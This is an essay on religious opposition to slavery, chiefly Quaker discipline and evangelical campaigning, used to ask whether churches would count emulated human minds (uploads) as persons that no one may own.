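# Religious abolitionism and whether religious communities would count emulated minds as persons

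## Emulated minds, souls and persons

Religious abolitionism is opposition to slavery on religious grounds, including campaigns to outlaw the slave trade and slavery. The Quakers, a small Protestant group, came to forbid their members to own slaves during the eighteenth century. Evangelicals (Protestants who stress personal conversion, the authority of the Bible and active reform) then led much of the campaigning that ended the British slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most British colonies in the 1830s. The Catholic Church was late to condemn slavery in general. Throughout this period, other clergy used the same scriptures to defend slavery.

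A similar dispute could arise over emulated minds. An emulated mind, also called an upload or an "em", is a working computer copy of a particular human brain, which would think and behave as that person did. It would run on a machine that somebody owns, and it might say that it was a Methodist and ask not to work on Sundays. Religious communities would have to decide whether it was a person, meaning a being with the moral standing of a human adult or child, whom no one may own. Nobody has emulated a human mind yet, so any claim about how a church or synagogue would respond is an inference from doctrine and from how such bodies treated enslaved people.

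### From brain to program

Emulating a brain would work roughly as *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes. While the subject is alive, researchers record the brain's activity to learn how its cells behave. After death, they fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and image every slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces each nerve cell and its connections through the stack, and people correct the errors. The result is a connectome, a complete map of the brain's wiring. The researchers then build a model that represents the cells and connections, adjust it until its activity matches the recordings, and attach it to a simulated or robotic body. Present mapping methods destroy the brain, so nobody could survive a full scan.

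An emulation reproduces the internal causes of the original's outputs, at some chosen level of detail, whereas a simulation only has to produce the same outputs. Zanichelli and colleagues use the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may match the writer's style and opinions, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. A true emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. Companies already sell chatbots that imitate the dead, and *AI and the Afterlife* (Mladin 2024), written for the British Christian think tank Theos, describes several of them. These chatbots are simulations, so a religious ruling about them would not settle what to say about an upload.

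Complete brain maps exist only for very small animals. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) reports the largest whole-brain map to date, with 166,700 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion. By 2025, researchers had mapped about one cubic millimetre of human brain tissue at this resolution, less than a millionth of the whole brain.

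A wiring map also falls short of an emulated mind. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and their wiring was mapped in 1986. Yet scientists have not managed to emulate its brain activity, as doctoral student Davy Deng points out in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* nonetheless calls human emulation "a matter of when, not if", and puts it a few decades away.

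A dispute in the spring of 2026 showed that lifelike behaviour is weak evidence that a brain has been copied. Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that about 140,000 modelled neurons exchange signals with a simulated body every 15 milliseconds, and that the fly walks to food, stops to groom off imaginary dust, and eats. The model largely lacks learning, hunger and hormones, and the engineers chose by hand how strongly certain neurons should drive the body. Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, replied with a fly body that ran on a worm's connectome and, after training, also walked. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, grants that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy".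 A pastor who had to judge a talking upload by its behaviour would face a much harder version of this problem.

### Why somebody would own it

An emulated mind needs hardware, electricity and maintenance, and whoever pays for these can switch it off. It is also a file, and companies already own, license and sell files. They could easily do the same with a stored scan.

The economist Robin Hanson has worked out the commercial side in most detail. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that brain emulations ("ems") become cheap, perhaps within a century, and asks what standard economics predicts. Copying matters most, because an employer can train one em for a job and then make a million copies, each with the same skills and the same memories up to the moment it was copied. Many copies would exist for a single task, often for about an hour of their own experience, and then end. Hanson's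 ems worry about "mind-theft", in which a thief who takes a copy can put it to work or torture it.

Hanson accepts that em slavery is possible but expects little profit in it. An owner's profit is the difference between what a slave's work earns and what the slave costs to keep, and competition among so many copies would push almost all wages to within about a factor of four of the cost of running the hardware. Even so, the profit may be large. If wages were four times the hardware cost, an owner who paid only for the hardware would keep three quarters of the earnings. The economist Bryan Caplan disputes Hanson's optimism on other grounds. Hanson also expects ems to be more religious than people are today, because he thinks that religious workers are more productive and that employers would copy the productive ones. If he is right about that, many of the ems whose status is in doubt would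 be religious believers.

In a hypothetical case, a carpenter who has been devout all her life dies, and technicians scan her brain. A company owns the scan. It starts two copies and hires one out to a furniture factory to run the cutting machines and the other to a builder to check staircase drawings. Both copies remember her baptism and ask to attend church. They are identical when they start, and by evening they have had different experiences, though each still gives the carpenter's name when asked.

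### Persons, souls and the image of God

The company in this story is a *legal person*, which means the law lets it hold rights and duties, so it can own the scan, sign the hiring contracts and sue over them. A legal person doesn't need a mind or moral standing, and having moral standing doesn't guarantee much legal protection. An enslaved woman in Virginia in 1850 was a person in the moral sense, but the law let somebody sell her. Likewise, a court could give the two carpenters some rights without considering them persons, or a church could consider them persons while the courts continued to treat them as equipment.

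Religious arguments about the copies would mostly be about the *soul*, which religions hold to be what makes a living being a someone. Some traditions think of the soul as a separate thing that inhabits the body, others think of it as the form of the body, and others use "soul" to describe the whole person. *Ensoulment* is when a soul comes to exist in a particular being. Catholic teaching holds that God creates each human soul directly. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, followed Aristotle in thinking that the rational soul arrives some weeks after conception. A rival Christian view, which goes back to Tertullian around the year 200 and was accepted by many Lutherans, is that parents pass the soul on to their children along with the body. All these accounts start from human reproduction, but the carpenter's copies have no parents in the ordinary sense and begin to exist when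 a program starts.

Jews and Christians base human dignity on the *image of God*, in which Genesis 1:27 says human beings were created. Genesis 9:6 gives this likeness as the reason murder is forbidden. Theologians have never agreed on what the likeness consists of. Many older theologians identified it with reason, while later writers have tended to identify it with the relationship between human beings and God, or with the task of ruling the earth on God's behalf. Žalec (2025), in *The Plausibility of Mind Uploading*, notes that uploading adds a new puzzle about how many copies of the same person can correspond to the image of God. He also raises the meaning of the sacraments. Christians generally hold that a person receives baptism only once, and both of the carpenter's copies remember the same baptism.

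### Three Christian accounts of the soul

"Am I a mind only, or an embodied soul?" Mladin asks. Christians have given at least three worked-out answers.

*Substance dualism* says that soul and body are two distinct things, joined in life. René Descartes gave the view its modern form in 1641, when he described the mind as a thing that thinks and takes up no space, and the body as a thing that takes up space and does not think. Richard Swinburne, its best-known recent Christian defender, holds that the soul is the one part a person cannot lose. In one of his arguments, he imagines a surgeon who moves the two halves of a patient's brain into two different bodies. Both people who wake up may remember being the patient. Swinburne argues that we could know every physical fact about them and still not know which of them, if either, the patient had become, so there must be a further fact, which the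 soul supplies. Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes in 1643 how a thing that takes up no space could move a body, and many philosophers think that nobody has answered her. Dualists must also explain why brain damage can change a person's character so thoroughly if character belongs to the soul.

Writers on uploading use the word "dualism" in a different sense. Žalec says that the idea of uploading rests on two assumptions. The one he calls "dualistic" is that a mind does not depend on the particular material that carries it. The other is functionalist, and holds that what matters to a mind is its structure. Most people who hope for uploading are materialists and do not believe in an immaterial soul. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist at the McGovern Institute, nevertheless calls their project a "secular repackaging" of the immortal soul.

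*Hylomorphism*, the view of Aristotle and Aquinas, holds that the soul is the form of the body, what makes its matter a living human being rather than a corpse, and not a separate thing inside it. Aristotle thought that asking whether soul and body are one was as pointless as asking whether wax and the shape pressed into it are one. The same soul accounts for digestion, sight and thought. Aquinas added that no bodily organ does the work of understanding, and concluded that the human soul can exist after death, though in an incomplete state until the resurrection. He wrote in a commentary on Paul, "My soul is not I." In 1312 the Council of Vienne made it Catholic doctrine that the rational soul is of itself the form of the human body. Critics ask how a form can outlast the thing it forms, and suspect that Aquinas reintroduced dualism to preserve the afterlife. His followers disagree about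 whether the dead person exists between death and resurrection or only the soul does.

*Christian physicalism* holds that human persons are wholly physical, with no separable soul, and that their hope of life after death depends on God raising them. Nancey Murphy, a philosopher who taught at Fuller Theological Seminary in California, has defended a version in which mental and spiritual life are real capacities of a complex body and cannot be reduced to descriptions of cells. Supporters of physicalism point out that the Hebrew word translated as "soul" in older Bibles often means the whole living creature, and that the New Testament promises resurrection. They also think physicalism fits better with the findings of neuroscience. A critic may say that if nothing of a person survives death, God would be making a replica rather than raising the same person. Peter van Inwagen, a Christian materialist,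 suggested in 1978 that God might secretly remove and preserve the real corpse and leave a look-alike to rot. He meant only to show that resurrection is possible for a physical being. Other physicalists find this suggestion too strange and look for some other link between the person who died and the person who rises.

### Four questions to keep apart

Neuroscientists cannot currently determine whether either of the two carpenters is conscious. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out of their survey. At the McGovern Institute, Ila Fiete thinks that moving a consciousness to a machine could be possible, while Lienkaemper doubts that we have a good enough theory of consciousness to trust any measurement of it.

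Whether a religion would count emulated minds as persons is a separate question from whether they can feel anything. Most Christians think that cows feel pain but do not regard them as persons. Catholic teaching counts a patient in a deep coma as a person, even though the patient may feel nothing. A church might therefore accept that emulated minds suffer and still deny that they are persons. It might also decide that they are persons, or that it is safer to treat them as persons, without a settled view of what, if anything, they experience.

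A religion that considered emulated minds persons would still have to decide whether owning them was wrong. It would be wrong under the definition given above, which says that no one may own a person. Historical churches did not use that definition. For centuries they baptised enslaved people, buried them as Christians and taught that they had immortal souls, but many of these churches also allowed them to be sold.

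Finally, members might not act on their belief that emulated minds are persons. It is easy to believe a practice is wrong when other people would have to make the sacrifices to end it, and it can be easy even for those who continue the practice themselves. In 1773 the Virginia politician Patrick Henry wrote to a Quaker that he could not justify slaveholding, but he went on owning slaves because it was inconvenient to live without them. Similarly, a denomination could resolve that both carpenters are persons and that hiring them out is a sin, while its members kept buying the staircases.

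## How Quakers came to ban slaveholding

In the 1770s American Quakers stopped accepting inconvenience as an excuse for fellow Quakers to keep slaves. Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, the governing body for Quakers in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, ruled in 1776 that members who kept slaves would lose their membership. Four Quakers had written a case against slavery in 1688. Most of the arguments were available by then, but the Society of Friends, as Quakers call themselves, took another 88 years to act on them.

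The Society began in England in the mid-seventeenth century. Its members had no paid clergy, refused to fight or swear oaths, and worshipped in silence until somebody felt moved by God to speak. Many who crossed the Atlantic bought slaves. William Penn, the Quaker founder of Pennsylvania, told his steward in 1685 to buy slaves rather than indentured servants because he could hold them for life, as Jean Soderlund (2023) notes in *John Woolman’s Intersecting Testimonies against Enslavement, Colonialism and the Rum Trade*.

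### The Quaker case against slavery

Quakers hold that God gives an inward light to every human being. George Fox, the founder of the movement, told slaveholders in Barbados in 1671 that Christ had died for Black and white people alike. Few Quaker owners disputed this. *Quakers and Slavery* (Soderlund, 1985) reports that they answered that everyone could receive the light, but that this did not make everyone socially equal. Quaker abolitionists mostly agreed about social equality, and probably none of them considered Black people their social equals. They objected to slavery because a master could force his will on a slave and so keep the slave from God. For example, an owner who sold a husband away from his wife practically forced both of them into adultery.

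The Golden Rule comes up in almost every Quaker protest against slavery. William Edmundson, an Irish Quaker who had travelled with Fox, asked American Friends in the 1670s which of them would want to be enslaved with no hope of freedom.

Another argument came from Quaker pacifism. Raiders in Africa took captives by war and kidnapping, so whoever bought a slave was paying for violence and receiving stolen goods. Owners said they treated their slaves well and never beat them. Abolitionists replied that even a gentle master relied on the threat of force, since without it the slaves could leave.

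Abolitionists also thought slavery was bad for the owner. Friends were supposed to live plainly and work hard, and owning slaves made it easy to show off and be idle. Abolitionists thought owners' children grew up lazy.

Some of these arguments would apply less well to emulated minds. The argument from theft would probably be much weaker if the original person had agreed to be scanned and copied. The Golden Rule would persuade only people who already believed that an emulation was someone they could change places with, which Quaker slaveholders had never seriously denied about the people they owned. The argument about the owner's character doesn't depend on that belief. A Quaker could hold that it is bad for anyone to spend all day giving orders to something that talks like a person and cannot leave, whether or not it is a person.

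### Fox's advice and the Germantown protest

Fox never condemned slavery. He spent three months in Barbados, partly in the house of Thomas Rous, a rich Quaker planter related to him by marriage. He advised Friends there to bring their slaves to worship, respect their marriages, restrain cruel overseers and free them after a term of years. An eyewitness wrote that the term was 30 years, but the editor of Fox's published journal changed it to "certain years". Frost, in *George Fox's Ambiguous Anti-slavery Legacy*, argues that this vagueness helped slaveholders, who could quote the founder and put off freeing anyone. Edmundson went further when he returned to the colonies in 1675, and called perpetual slavery unlawful. The Barbados assembly soon banned masters from bringing slaves to Quaker meetings.

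In April 1688 Francis Daniel Pastorius, Gerret Hendericks and the brothers Derick and Abraham op den Graeff, all from Germantown, near Philadelphia, wrote the first organised protest against slavery in the American colonies. They begin by describing how people at sea fear a strange ship, in case it is Turkish and they end up as slaves in Turkey. In the same passage, quoted in Historic Arch Street Meeting House's *1688 Germantown Quaker Petition Against Slavery*, they say that Christians who enslave people are worse than the Turks. They insist that the Golden Rule applies whatever a person's colour, and that people who think stealing is wrong should not buy what others have stolen.

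No higher meeting answered these arguments. The monthly meeting thought the matter too weighty to decide and sent it to the quarterly meeting, which sent it to the yearly meeting for the same reason. Mueller's *Early Protests* recounts that the yearly meeting declined to give a judgment because the question affected Quakers in so many other places. The protest was then forgotten so thoroughly that Philadelphia Yearly Meeting's *Brief Statement of the Rise and Progress of the Testimony*, published in 1843, expressed fear that no copy existed. It was found the next year, went missing again, and turned up in 2005.

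### Deciding without a vote

The protest had passed up through the ordinary levels of Quaker meetings. Local groups prepared business for a monthly meeting, which admitted and disciplined members. Several monthly meetings reported to a quarterly meeting, and the quarterly meetings reported to a yearly meeting, which made the rules. All of these bodies made decisions without voting. Members talked until the presiding clerk could record a "sense of the meeting", a general agreement that they took to reflect God's will. If enough respected members ("weighty Friends") were unconvinced, the existing rule remained in force.

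Chester, a group of Quaker meetings south-west of Philadelphia, pressed for action against slave buying for two decades, and progress was slow. In 1711 its Friends complained that members were buying slaves and encouraging imports. Philadelphia Yearly Meeting asked its London counterpart for advice, and London admitted that the slave trade broke the Golden Rule but would not forbid it. Chester tried again in 1715, and the yearly meeting told Friends to stop judging one another for keeping slaves. After a third attempt in 1716, the yearly meeting asked Friends to avoid buying newly imported slaves so as not to offend those who objected, but explained that this was "only caution and not censure".

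In 1729 the Chester meeting asked why Friends who were forbidden to import slaves could still buy them from an importer. The yearly meeting put the question to its local meetings. Shrewsbury, in New Jersey, and the meetings around Gloucester and Salem wanted a stricter rule. Chesterfield Monthly Meeting, also in New Jersey, opposed any change, and Soderlund finds that its refusal kept first its own quarterly meeting and then the whole yearly meeting from acting.

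Slaveholders also controlled what Quakers could print. Members needed permission from a committee, the Overseers of the Press, which approved nothing against slavery before 1753. Publishing without permission could lead to *disownment*, or removal from membership. A conference paper, *Scripture, Silence, and Institutional Power* (2026), reports that at least five of the seven overseers owned slaves by the 1740s, and attributes the long delay more to this power than to any weakness in the arguments. That explanation seems right but incomplete, because the Chesterfield Friends had heard Chester's proposal and did not want it, so some of the delay came from disagreement.

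Benjamin Lay had no patience with Quaker slaveholding. He had seen slavery in Barbados before he moved to the Philadelphia area in the early 1730s. According to HistoryNet, he stood outside a meetinghouse one winter Sunday with one leg bare in the snow, and when worshippers worried about his health, he asked why they did not worry about their half-clothed slaves. He once kidnapped a Quaker child to show the parents what African families suffered. In 1737 he published, without the overseers' permission, a book that called all slaveholders apostates, and Abington Monthly Meeting disowned him. An English meeting had disowned him years earlier.

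Lay came to the yearly meeting of September 1738 anyway, with a military uniform and a sword under his plain Quaker coat. He told the slaveholders that they might as well throw off their plain coats too, then ran the sword through a hollowed-out book containing a bladder of red juice, splashing the Friends sitting nearby. The meeting told its clerk, John Kinsey, to announce publicly that Quakers were not responsible for Lay. He lived in a cave near Abington for years afterwards, and some Friends visited him there.

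### Woolman's visits and the ban

John Woolman, a New Jersey Quaker, shared most of Lay's views but never broke with the Society. In 1742, when he was in his early twenties, his employer sold a Black woman and asked him to write the bill of sale. Woolman wrote it, then told his employer and the buyer that he believed slavekeeping was inconsistent with Christianity. He drafted an essay on the subject in 1746 but held it back until 1754. The overseers approved it that year, and *Some Considerations on the Keeping of Negroes* reached more readers than any earlier antislavery essay by a Quaker.

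That same year the yearly meeting sent its members a letter against slavery. Kaharas points out in *1754* that it closely resembles Woolman's essay, and one editor of Woolman's journal thought Woolman wrote it. But the Philadelphia delegates had raised the concern, and one of them was Anthony Benezet, a schoolteacher. The yearly meeting's own historians later supposed that Benezet wrote the letter.

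Woolman travelled through the colonies to talk to Quaker slaveholders, often in their homes. If enslaved people waited on him during a stay, he paid them or their owner before he left. This embarrassed his hosts, who could not easily accuse him of bad manners. He also gave up sugar, rum and dyed cloth because enslaved people produced them.

By 1758 Pennsylvania was at war. Many Friends saw the fighting on the frontier as a punishment from God, and Quaker politicians had given up seats in the assembly to avoid running a war. At that year's yearly meeting, Woolman spoke against any further delay. The meeting urged members to free their slaves, barred those who bought or sold slaves from positions in the Society, and sent a committee that included Woolman to visit the owners. Haverford College's *Manumitted* (2021) describes the decision as against slave trading only, whereas Frost quotes wording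 that also covers keeping slaves. The two accounts are compatible if the meeting condemned both practices but punished only trading, so that owners who neither bought nor sold slaves were visited but not penalized.

London Yearly Meeting made slave trading a disownable offence in 1761, 46 years before Parliament outlawed the British trade. Philadelphia tightened its rules on trading in 1774, and two years later made it an offence to own a slave. Committees went back to the remaining owners, often several times, and recorded the deeds by which owners freed people. No meeting under Philadelphia disowned a member for refusing to free slaves until 1778. A disowned Quaker could still come to worship, but lost any say in the Society's business and much of his standing among his neighbours.

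The procedure that had delayed the ban also made it hard to evade. By the time the rule came, any owner who meant to resist had sat through years of argument and at least one visit, and he could not say that a narrow majority had imposed it. Since 1743 each monthly meeting had also had to answer a written question every year about whether its members were importing or buying slaves, so local Friends knew who the owners were. Civil law was less dependable, because the Crown could strike it down, as it did when Pennsylvania put a duty of £20 on each imported slave in 1712, but the Crown had no power to restore a disowned Quaker to membership.

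Colonial law could still hinder a ban. Virginia did not let owners free slaves on their own authority until 1782, and Virginia Yearly Meeting made slaveholding a disownable offence in 1784. These dates come from *Black Resistance in the Ending of Quaker Slaveholding in Virginia and Maryland* (Fussell 2022), which lists nine steps that Friends in those two colonies took between 1756 and 1809. In the later steps, meetings closed loopholes by disciplining members who owned nobody but worked as overseers on someone else's plantation or rented a neighbour's slaves. A church that forbade its members to own emulated minds would probably also have to decide whether they could hire them by the hour.

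Fussell also argues that enslaved people did at least as much as Woolman to change Quaker minds. In 1759 James, an enslaved boy of 14, asked his owner's son Warner Mifflin, also 14, whether James's children would have to work in the fields so that Mifflin's could study. Mifflin was angry and embarrassed, and never forgot the question. He later freed the people he held and became a prominent abolitionist. In 1763 a former Quaker in Maryland shot dead Nace, who had escaped from him. The local meeting quickly disowned three young members who had joined the armed search, though it might have done so just because they carried weapons. Mifflin's memory is better evidence, but it concerns only one man. Still, owners who had to hunt people down could hardly keep believing that their slaveholding was peaceful.

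### Whether conviction or falling ownership came first

Quaker leaders may have banned slavery because they had come to think it wrong, or because they had few slaves left to lose. By Soderlund's count, about 70 percent of Philadelphia Yearly Meeting's leaders were slaveholders between 1681 and 1705, and only about 10 percent by 1756. Slaveholders still dominated the meeting in the 1730s and 1740s, and opponents of slavery took control early in the 1750s. So slaveholding among the leaders had fallen sharply before the decision of 1758, and two decades before the ban.

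The figures do not show why it collapsed. Some of the change came from turnover, as old slaveholding leaders such as Kinsey died and men without slaves replaced them. Some slaveholders also acted from conviction. Of the six who died in Woolman's township in the 1740s, four freed at least one person, though no Quaker rule required it. Quakers in Chester had begun to protest in 1711, while slavery in the region was still growing.

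Money mattered too, though the evidence is weaker. *The Act of Manumission*, a student paper by Sottile, reports that the share of slaveholders in Philadelphia's upper class fell from 60 to 50 percent between 1730 and 1750. Among craftsmen and the middle class, it rose from under 36 percent to over 70 percent in the twenty years before the war. A rich merchant could hire immigrants instead, but a baker with one slave might lose most of his profit by freeing him. These figures seem to cover the whole city, not just Quakers. If Quakers followed the same pattern, the leaders who agreed to the ban were asking poorer members to bear most of the financial loss.

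Most likely, a minority became convinced first, slave ownership among the leaders then fell for mixed reasons, and the ban followed once the people in charge had little to lose by it. Conviction was necessary, since many other people in Pennsylvania had few slaves and banned nothing. But this evidence suggests that turning conviction into a rule also required a change of leadership.

### From discipline to campaigning

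Quakers did not always welcome the people they freed. When a Black couple wanted a Quaker wedding, Woolman's local Friends refused them the meetinghouse, so Woolman held the wedding at his home. Soderlund concludes that the reformers won only after they had weakened their aims, and that they left the later antislavery movement a gradual, paternalistic and segregated model.

For most of this period Friends had been trying to end slaveholding within their own Society. Benezet did most to turn their attention to slavery outside it. He filled his pamphlets with reports from travellers and slave traders, so that readers who did not care for Quaker theology could see what happened on the African coast. He also wrote to influential people elsewhere. Christian History Institute's *Seeking freedom* lists the English lawyer Granville Sharp, the Methodist leader John Wesley and Queen Charlotte among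 them. Pennsylvania Quakers founded an antislavery society in 1775, while their own yearly meeting was still dealing with members who held slaves. London Yearly Meeting had declared in 1772 that slavery was a reproach to Christianity whoever practised it, and in 1783 British Friends petitioned Parliament against the slave trade.

On 22 May 1787 twelve men met at a Quaker printer's shop in London and formed the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade. Nine were Quakers, including William Dillwyn, who had grown up in America as a pupil of Benezet. The other three, including Sharp and the young campaigner Thomas Clarkson, were Anglicans. The committee needed them because Quakers could organise, print and pay for a campaign but could not make their case in Parliament, as they refused to swear the oath required to sit there.

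## How evangelicals turned against slavery

Forty years before the London committee met, George Whitefield, an Anglican clergyman and the most famous evangelical preacher in the English-speaking world, was trying to get slavery legalised in Georgia. He had founded an orphanage there, and he told the trustees who ran the colony and had banned slavery that Georgia would never prosper without slavery. The ban ended in 1751. When Whitefield died in 1770, more than fifty slaves were working the orphanage's land.

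Whitefield had once sounded more like an abolitionist. The historian John Coffey compares two of his letters in *Evangelicals, Slavery & the Slave Trade*. In 1739 Whitefield wrote that the treatment of slaves in the southern colonies made his blood run cold, and he warned cruel masters of God's vengeance, though he declined to say whether Christians might buy slaves. By 1751 he had "no doubt" that Christians might keep slaves, because Abraham had. He added that people who had never known liberty might not find slavery so irksome. That argument would hardly apply to an emulated mind, which would remember the original person's free life unless someone had deleted those memories.

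Jonathan Edwards was the leading theologian of the American revivals. As a young minister, he travelled to Newport, Rhode Island, and bought a fourteen-year-old African girl named Venus for £80. He admitted Black converts to full membership of his church in Massachusetts, but seated slaves in a separate area. When another congregation criticised its minister for owning slaves, Edwards wrote a biblical defence of him. He did condemn the slave trade, which had supplied some of his own slaves, because it hindered the conversion of Africa.

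John Newton, who later wrote "Amazing Grace", became deeply religious while working on slave ships. In December 1752, as a captain, he discovered a plot among the slaves below deck, put some boys in irons and used thumbscrews to make them confess. He later wrote that he had never known sweeter hours with God than on his last two slaving voyages. He left the trade in 1754 only because he fell ill. In the autobiography he published ten years later, he regretted his blasphemy and drunkenness but expressed no remorse for trading in slaves.

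### What changed in the 1770s and 1780s

In 1791 Edwards's son, also called Jonathan, told an antislavery society in Connecticut that thirty years earlier hardly anyone in the country had thought slavery wrong. He compared his father's generation to Abraham and Jacob, who took several wives without knowing it was a sin. He said that people who had since learned better had no such excuse.

Coffey traces the change to several influences that arrived together. Quakers supplied facts and arguments. One of them, Anthony Benezet, wrote to evangelicals as likely allies because they shared his dislike of half-hearted religion. He failed to persuade Whitefield or Whitefield's patron, the Countess of Huntingdon, who more than doubled the number of slaves at the orphanage after Whitefield died. He had more success with John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, and the Philadelphia physician Benjamin Rush.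 Evangelicals were also reading philosophers who taught benevolence and natural rights. American preachers who denounced British tyranny began to notice the slaves around them. In Britain, evangelicals saw the loss of the American colonies as a punishment from God and looked for the sin that had caused it.

One group of evangelicals met at Barham Court, a country house at Teston in Kent. Margaret Middleton, one of its hostesses, was the wife of a senior naval official, and the local vicar, James Ramsay, had seen slavery in the Caribbean. At first the group mainly wanted missionaries to reach the slaves. They reasoned that planters who could no longer buy replacements from Africa would have to treat their slaves well enough to keep them alive, and might also let missionaries in. Thomas Clarkson and a young member of Parliament, William Wilberforce, pledged themselves to the cause there in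 1786.

Some abolitionists hated slavery before they became evangelicals. Wilberforce said he had long opposed the slave trade by the time of his conversion in 1785. James Stephen, a lawyer who became the campaign's chief strategist, recalled that as a young man he had despised evangelical religion and already thought slavery the greatest of evils. He wrote that it would be nearer the truth to say that his hostility to slavery had made him a Christian. Stephen was answering opponents who called him a religious fanatic, so he had a motive to play down his faith. But Newton's case suggests that conversion was not enough. In *William Wilberforce and the Ambiguities of Christian Antislavery*, Coffey concludes that evangelical religion intensified objections to slavery that Wilberforce already knew, and recast slavery as an offence against God for which the whole nation had to repent.

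### The arguments that persuaded them

The law of Moses punishes man-stealing, the kidnapping and selling of a person, with death (Exodus 21:16). Ottobah Cugoano, a former slave, printed the verse on the title page of his 1787 book against slavery (Coffey 2006, *The abolition of the slave trade*).

In *Thoughts upon slavery* (1774), Wesley argued, much as the Quakers had, that planters were guilty even if they had kidnapped nobody and had paid for their slaves. He wrote that "men-buyers are exactly on a level with men-stealers". He held planters the guiltiest of all, because nobody else in the trade would act without their money.

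For much of the pamphlet Wesley set the Bible aside and argued from natural justice. He borrowed his main argument from the English jurist William Blackstone, who had rejected the three ways a person could become a slave under Roman law. The first was capture in war. Blackstone replied that a soldier may kill an enemy only when he must, and taking a prisoner shows that he did not need to kill him, so he cannot claim the prisoner's life or labour in return for sparing him. The second was selling oneself. A sale requires payment, but anything paid to a slave belongs at once to his master, so the seller would receive nothing. The third was being born to a slave, but if neither parent could rightly be enslaved, the child could not inherit slavery.

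The point about price could matter for emulated minds. Suppose that before she died, the carpenter signed a contract that put her copies to work without pay. A follower of Wesley could ask what the copies had received for their labour.

Abolitionists also quoted Acts 17:26, where Paul says that God made all nations "of one blood". They used it against writers such as Edward Long, a historian of Jamaica who compared Africans to orangutans. Olaudah Equiano, a formerly enslaved Methodist, argued from the same verse that Black and white people should be free to marry, and he married an Englishwoman. His 1789 autobiography went through nine English editions in five years. The poet William Cowper, a friend of Newton's, wrote that God's love "has paid one price for all", meaning that Christ had died for Africans and Europeans alike.

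An emulated mind has no blood, and its only link to Adam and Eve is that it was copied from the brain of one of their descendants. Christians who base human equality on common ancestry would have to decide whether copying counts as descent. Cowper's argument might be easier to extend to emulated minds, since it depends on whom Christ died for. A sceptic would answer that Christ died for the person who was copied, not for the copies.

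Other readers may have cared little about Africans but feared for Britain. In *Thoughts upon the African Slave Trade* (1788), Newton admitted that he "never had a scruple" about the trade while he was in it. He thought the nation had missed the evil for the same reasons he had, inattention and self-interest. Now that the facts were known, he believed, it faced ruin unless it repented. Even if the trade supplied a main part of the public revenue, he would tell the government to keep the money out of the treasury as "the price of blood", the priests' phrase for Judas's silver in Matthew's Gospel. He also gave a practical reason to oppose the trade, which was that about 1,500 British seamen, he estimated, died in it every year. Newton described seeing slaves tortured with thumbscrews too, but did not say that he had used them.

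Wilberforce wrote in 1807 that his strongest motive was fear that God would punish Britain. Granville Sharp saw Caribbean hurricanes as a sign that the punishment had begun. Fewer Christians now see the weather as divine punishment, so warnings of national judgment would probably win fewer allies for emulated minds than they did for slaves.

Missionaries objected, more practically, that slavery kept people from living as Christians. Caribbean slaves needed passes to attend chapel and often had to work on Sundays. Owners could break up marriages, as Quakers had also complained, and many planters did not want slaves to read even the Bible. Wilberforce thought such moral evils were worse than the physical ones, because slavery denied "a rational and immortal being" any control over his own life.

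Some planters in the American South tried to meet this complaint by building chapels and keeping the Sabbath. Coffey cites the historian Ben Wright, who argues that evangelicals were less likely than Quakers to become abolitionists because they wanted as many converts as possible, and owners controlled access to the slaves.

### Wilberforce in Parliament

Wilberforce was rich, charming and a close friend of the prime minister, William Pitt. His first big speech against the slave trade, in May 1789, lasted three and a half hours. Members of Parliament resented speeches that turned into sermons, so he relied more on evidence about deaths and trade than on scripture. In February 1791 the dying Wesley sent him a letter, quoted in Methodist Heritage's *abolition anti slavery*, warning that unless God had raised him up for this task, "you will be worn out by the opposition of men and devils". Two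 months later the Commons rejected Wilberforce's bill by 163 votes to 88. In 1792 it voted to end the trade gradually, but the vote achieved nothing. The French Revolution and the slave revolt in what is now Haiti then frightened many members away from reform.

Stephen found a way round them in 1806. He proposed that the government stop British traders from supplying slaves to foreign colonies, and present the ban as a war measure against France. Wilberforce kept a low profile in the debates, because his "suspicious face" would have given the plan away. By one historian's estimate, the law ended at least two-thirds of the British trade. In February 1807 the Commons voted 283 to 16 to abolish the rest.

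Ending the slave trade freed nobody who was already a slave. When another member of Parliament suggested in 1807 that slavery itself should be abolished next, Wilberforce objected that immediate emancipation would injure the slaves and ruin the colonies. He expected planters to treat their slaves better once they could not replace them, and missionaries to prepare the slaves for freedom. For several years in the 1810s he and his friends helped to manage slave plantations on Crown land in Berbice, now part of Guyana. He became uneasy only gradually. In 1818 he listed in his diary the passages in which the Hebrew prophets condemn oppression, and concluded that he must "set to Work". The Anti-Slavery Society that he and his allies founded in 1823 still asked for gradual emancipation.

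### Chapels, sugar and petitions

The London committee appealed to both the public and Parliament, although Wesley had written in 1774 that appealing to either would probably do no good. Clarkson travelled 35,000 miles between 1787 and 1794, collecting evidence and setting up local committees. The Plymouth committee produced a diagram showing how the owners of the slave ship *Brookes* packed people between its decks, and the London committee soon reprinted it.

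Huzzey's *A Microhistory of British Anti-Slavery Petitioning* uses Plymouth's records to show how a town organized a petition. A few supporters met in private to draft the petition and decide who would speak. They then signed a request for the mayor to call a public meeting, and if the meeting approved the petition, townspeople signed it. Nearly a quarter of the men who signed the 1826 request also supported the Church Missionary Society. They disagreed about other questions, including whether Catholics should sit in Parliament, but they already knew how to run a committee and raise money for a cause. In 1823 Clarkson advised building a new national network from the mailing lists of the Church Missionary Society, the Bible Society and the Wesleyan Methodists.

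Some congregations signed petitions on Sundays. In Manchester, hundreds of Methodists signed the city's petition at the communion table. Samuel Bradburn, the Methodist preacher who reported this, also urged his readers to give up West Indian sugar. He wrote that he had always hated slavery but had been an accessory to it by eating sugar. Between 300,000 and 400,000 people joined the boycott.

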